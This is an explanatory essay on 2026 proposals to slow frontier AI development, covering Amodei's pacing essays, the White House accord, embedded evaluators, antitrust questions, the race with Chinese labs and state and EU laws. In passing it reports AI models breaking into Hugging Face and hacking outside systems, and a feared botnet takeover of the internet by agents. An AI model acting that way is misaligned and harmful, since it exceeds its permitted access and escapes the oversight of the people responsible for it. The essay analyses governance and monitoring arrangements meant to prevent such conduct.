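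In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Dario Amodei argues that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

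Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those models could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

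- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
- **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
- **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

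Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head competing labs, publicly supported the proposals the same day. Their agreement was striking, but it did not commit any of them to a particular speed.

Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all at lower prices than the models they replaced. This didn't break any promise, because Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and the only step he had committed to alone was embedded evaluators. Opus 5.5 mostly offered Fable 5.1's abilities and safeguards at a lower price, so it did little to advance the frontier.

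The releases fit awkwardly with Amodei's reasons for slowing down. His first concern was AI that speeds up AI research. An outside lab with a fixed budget could buy two and a half times as much of roughly the same research help from Opus 5.5 as from Fable 5.1. Each price cut also takes sales from competitors, who then need their next model sooner. A lab can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still compete as hard as it can until that happens, just as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model may want a slower race but refuse to slow down first.

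### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
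| Controls | Staff who train and run the models | Monitor abilities and alignment, and keep models from getting into other systems |
| Internal checks | A separate team inside the company | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | A committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes problems |

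The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The four layers are mainly about whether a company's controls work as intended, and much less about how strong they should be. A company could choose modest safeguards, run them properly and satisfy its auditor. It could also satisfy the accord with two days of testing before a release, since the accord sets no minimum.

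The accord could still make it harder for a lab to hide problems from its own board. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Independent directors who received regular reports would have been more likely to hear such warnings.

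The people involved disagreed about what should follow. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that Sacks treated the job as finished.

### Checking promises from the inside

Labs can't rely on each other's restraint unless they can check it, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for that. Anthropic admitted six METR staff in October. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI's evaluators come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's rules for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. OpenAI can redact confidential information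 and ask evaluators to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies, which could make conditional promises easier to verify. Neither lab wants to show the other its training plans, but an evaluator they both trust could tell each whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how either lab's models work. There is currently no agreed limit on speed for METR to check.

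Karpf doubts that these arrangements can work without legal enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR isn't independent or well staffed enough, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

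OpenAI's rules partly address another of Karpf's concerns, that evaluators will end up working for the companies they monitor. The rules include cooling-off periods, which could slow that movement if they are long enough. They don't address the objection about legal force. A lab under pressure from a cheaper rival could end the arrangement when it was most needed, although that would attract a lot of attention.

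In his November essay, Amodei moves closer to Karpf's position by asking for legislation. The law would require labs to assess risks, test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also control the pace of frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He still considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

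He also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks labs that comply with it should still be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks that even the standards Anthropic wants others to match are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, there would still be too much risk even if every lab met those standards.

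### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American competition law generally lets a company slow development on its own but restricts agreements between rivals to give customers less. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes xAI's Grok models. They say the companies agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They cite the employees' July statement and the executives' public replies to Amodei as evidence.

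The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide alone to slow down for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation. They object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", Huamani reports. The price cuts four days after the plaintiffs sued suggest that the companies were still competing, but the lawsuit is about the speed of development, and rivals could agree on that while still competing on price.

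Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. That is true of measures a lab can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or publishing its test methods. An agreement between labs to limit their pace is much riskier, and even a public promise to slow down if others do could look like an invitation to make such an agreement.

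Politicians showed little interest in granting an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the labs had approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption, which suggests they wanted much more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

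A speed limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. That may be the biggest practical advantage of Amodei's November proposals over his September ones. But Congress would have to be willing to pass such a law, and Trump had rejected calls for regulation in September.

### Rivals outside the agreement

None of the Chinese labs signed the accord. Leavy (2026) objects to Amodei's plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that if the leading American labs slow down and the Chinese labs don't, the American labs can gain only limited time before the others catch up.

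Suppose the leaders are g months ahead and cut their speed by a fraction s, while the followers continue at the leaders' old speed. The gap then closes after g/s months. By that time, the leaders have delayed their own progress by

s × (g/s) = g months

Developers with a four-month lead, roughly the average on Epoch AI's index in 2026, could cut their speed by half for eight months or by a quarter for 16 months before rivals caught up. However much they slowed down, they would gain four months for safety work, far less than the year or two Amodei wants.

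The result is more hopeful if followers depend on the leaders. If Chinese labs could manage only 80% of the leaders' old speed without new American models to copy, the leaders could slow down by a fifth forever and keep their lead. If the leaders cut their speed in half, they would stay ahead for just over 13 months and gain 6.7 months of extra time compared with keeping their old speed. Restricting followers' access to chips would have a similar effect, which helps explain why Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs three bills on chips, including one on chip security.

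An agreement with China would gain more time than any of these measures. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help during an emergency, but it is much less than a verified limit on development.

The danger of losing the lead is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but disputes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If he is right, the leaders could risk giving up more of their lead to work on safety.

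Open-weight models create a different problem because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. If a Chinese lab joined an agreement next year, the models it released this year would still be in circulation, so any limit would have to apply before release. Some American signatories also publish weights. OpenAI's framework treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new safety review, which is sensible because the lab can't control the model afterward.

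If labs agreed to limit how fast they develop their strongest models, cheap open-weight models would probably put less pressure on that limit than on expensive safeguards, because they compete mostly for work that doesn't need the newest abilities. If the leading labs slowed down for long, however, cheap models could do more and more of the work that customers now pay frontier prices for. A lab with large chip contracts might then decide it could no longer afford to wait.

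### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration spoke of "moat-digging", meaning that the labs wanted protection from competitors. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rules would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its competitors.

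Slowing down could also be profitable. Suppose again that a model earns $250 million a week until a rival matches it. If every lab slowed enough to lengthen the release window from 10 weeks to 20, the leader would earn another $2.5 billion from that model. It would wait longer for income from its next model but spend less on training. Customers would pay high prices for longer, which is the kind of harm competition law is meant to prevent.

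This only works if the followers slow down too. If they stay outside the agreement, they catch up sooner and the leaders lose money. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that covers everyone, which is also the kind most likely to make AI safer.

A speed limit would also restrict the leaders most, since a lab well below the frontier could keep catching up until it reached the limit. Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which is hard to reconcile with his administration's claim that the companies wanted regulation for protection. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, although Anthropic could still benefit from the rules.

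The risk of protecting incumbents depends a lot on who sets the limit. If a few labs agree on a limit in private, they can choose one that suits them. A legislature could apply rules only above a certain level of capability, pay for independent evaluators and leave companies free to compete on price. The labs would still have influence, since they would lobby over where to set that level, but legislation would answer the claim that they were making rules for themselves.

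### The legal minimum

Some promises no longer depend on what rivals do because the law requires them. GovAI notes that companies' voluntary frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models and notify the state of serious safety incidents |
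| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |

Labs can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based largely on the code, in which a lab identifies risks, analyses them and decides which are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI uses its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

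These laws require a process more than a particular level of safety. California, for example, can penalise a lab for breaking its own framework, but the lab largely decides what it promises in the framework. It can include a clause like OpenAI's or remove a commitment as Anthropic did, provided it publishes and explains the change. Because the promises are enforceable, cautious company lawyers may even advise labs to promise less.

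California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. A lab earning $250 million a week makes that in about 40 minutes. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. That equals eight weeks of the hypothetical lab's earnings, so a fine that size could make several weeks of extra testing worthwhile.

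The cheapest competitors may not have to meet the full legal minimum. California's main requirements apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. MiniMax and Z.ai were both far below that in 2025. The EU has no revenue threshold for its most capable category of models, and its rules apply to foreign companies that offer those models in Europe. But the EU will find it hard to collect a fine from a lab that has no office or sales there and only posts its weights online, and people in Europe can still download the model.
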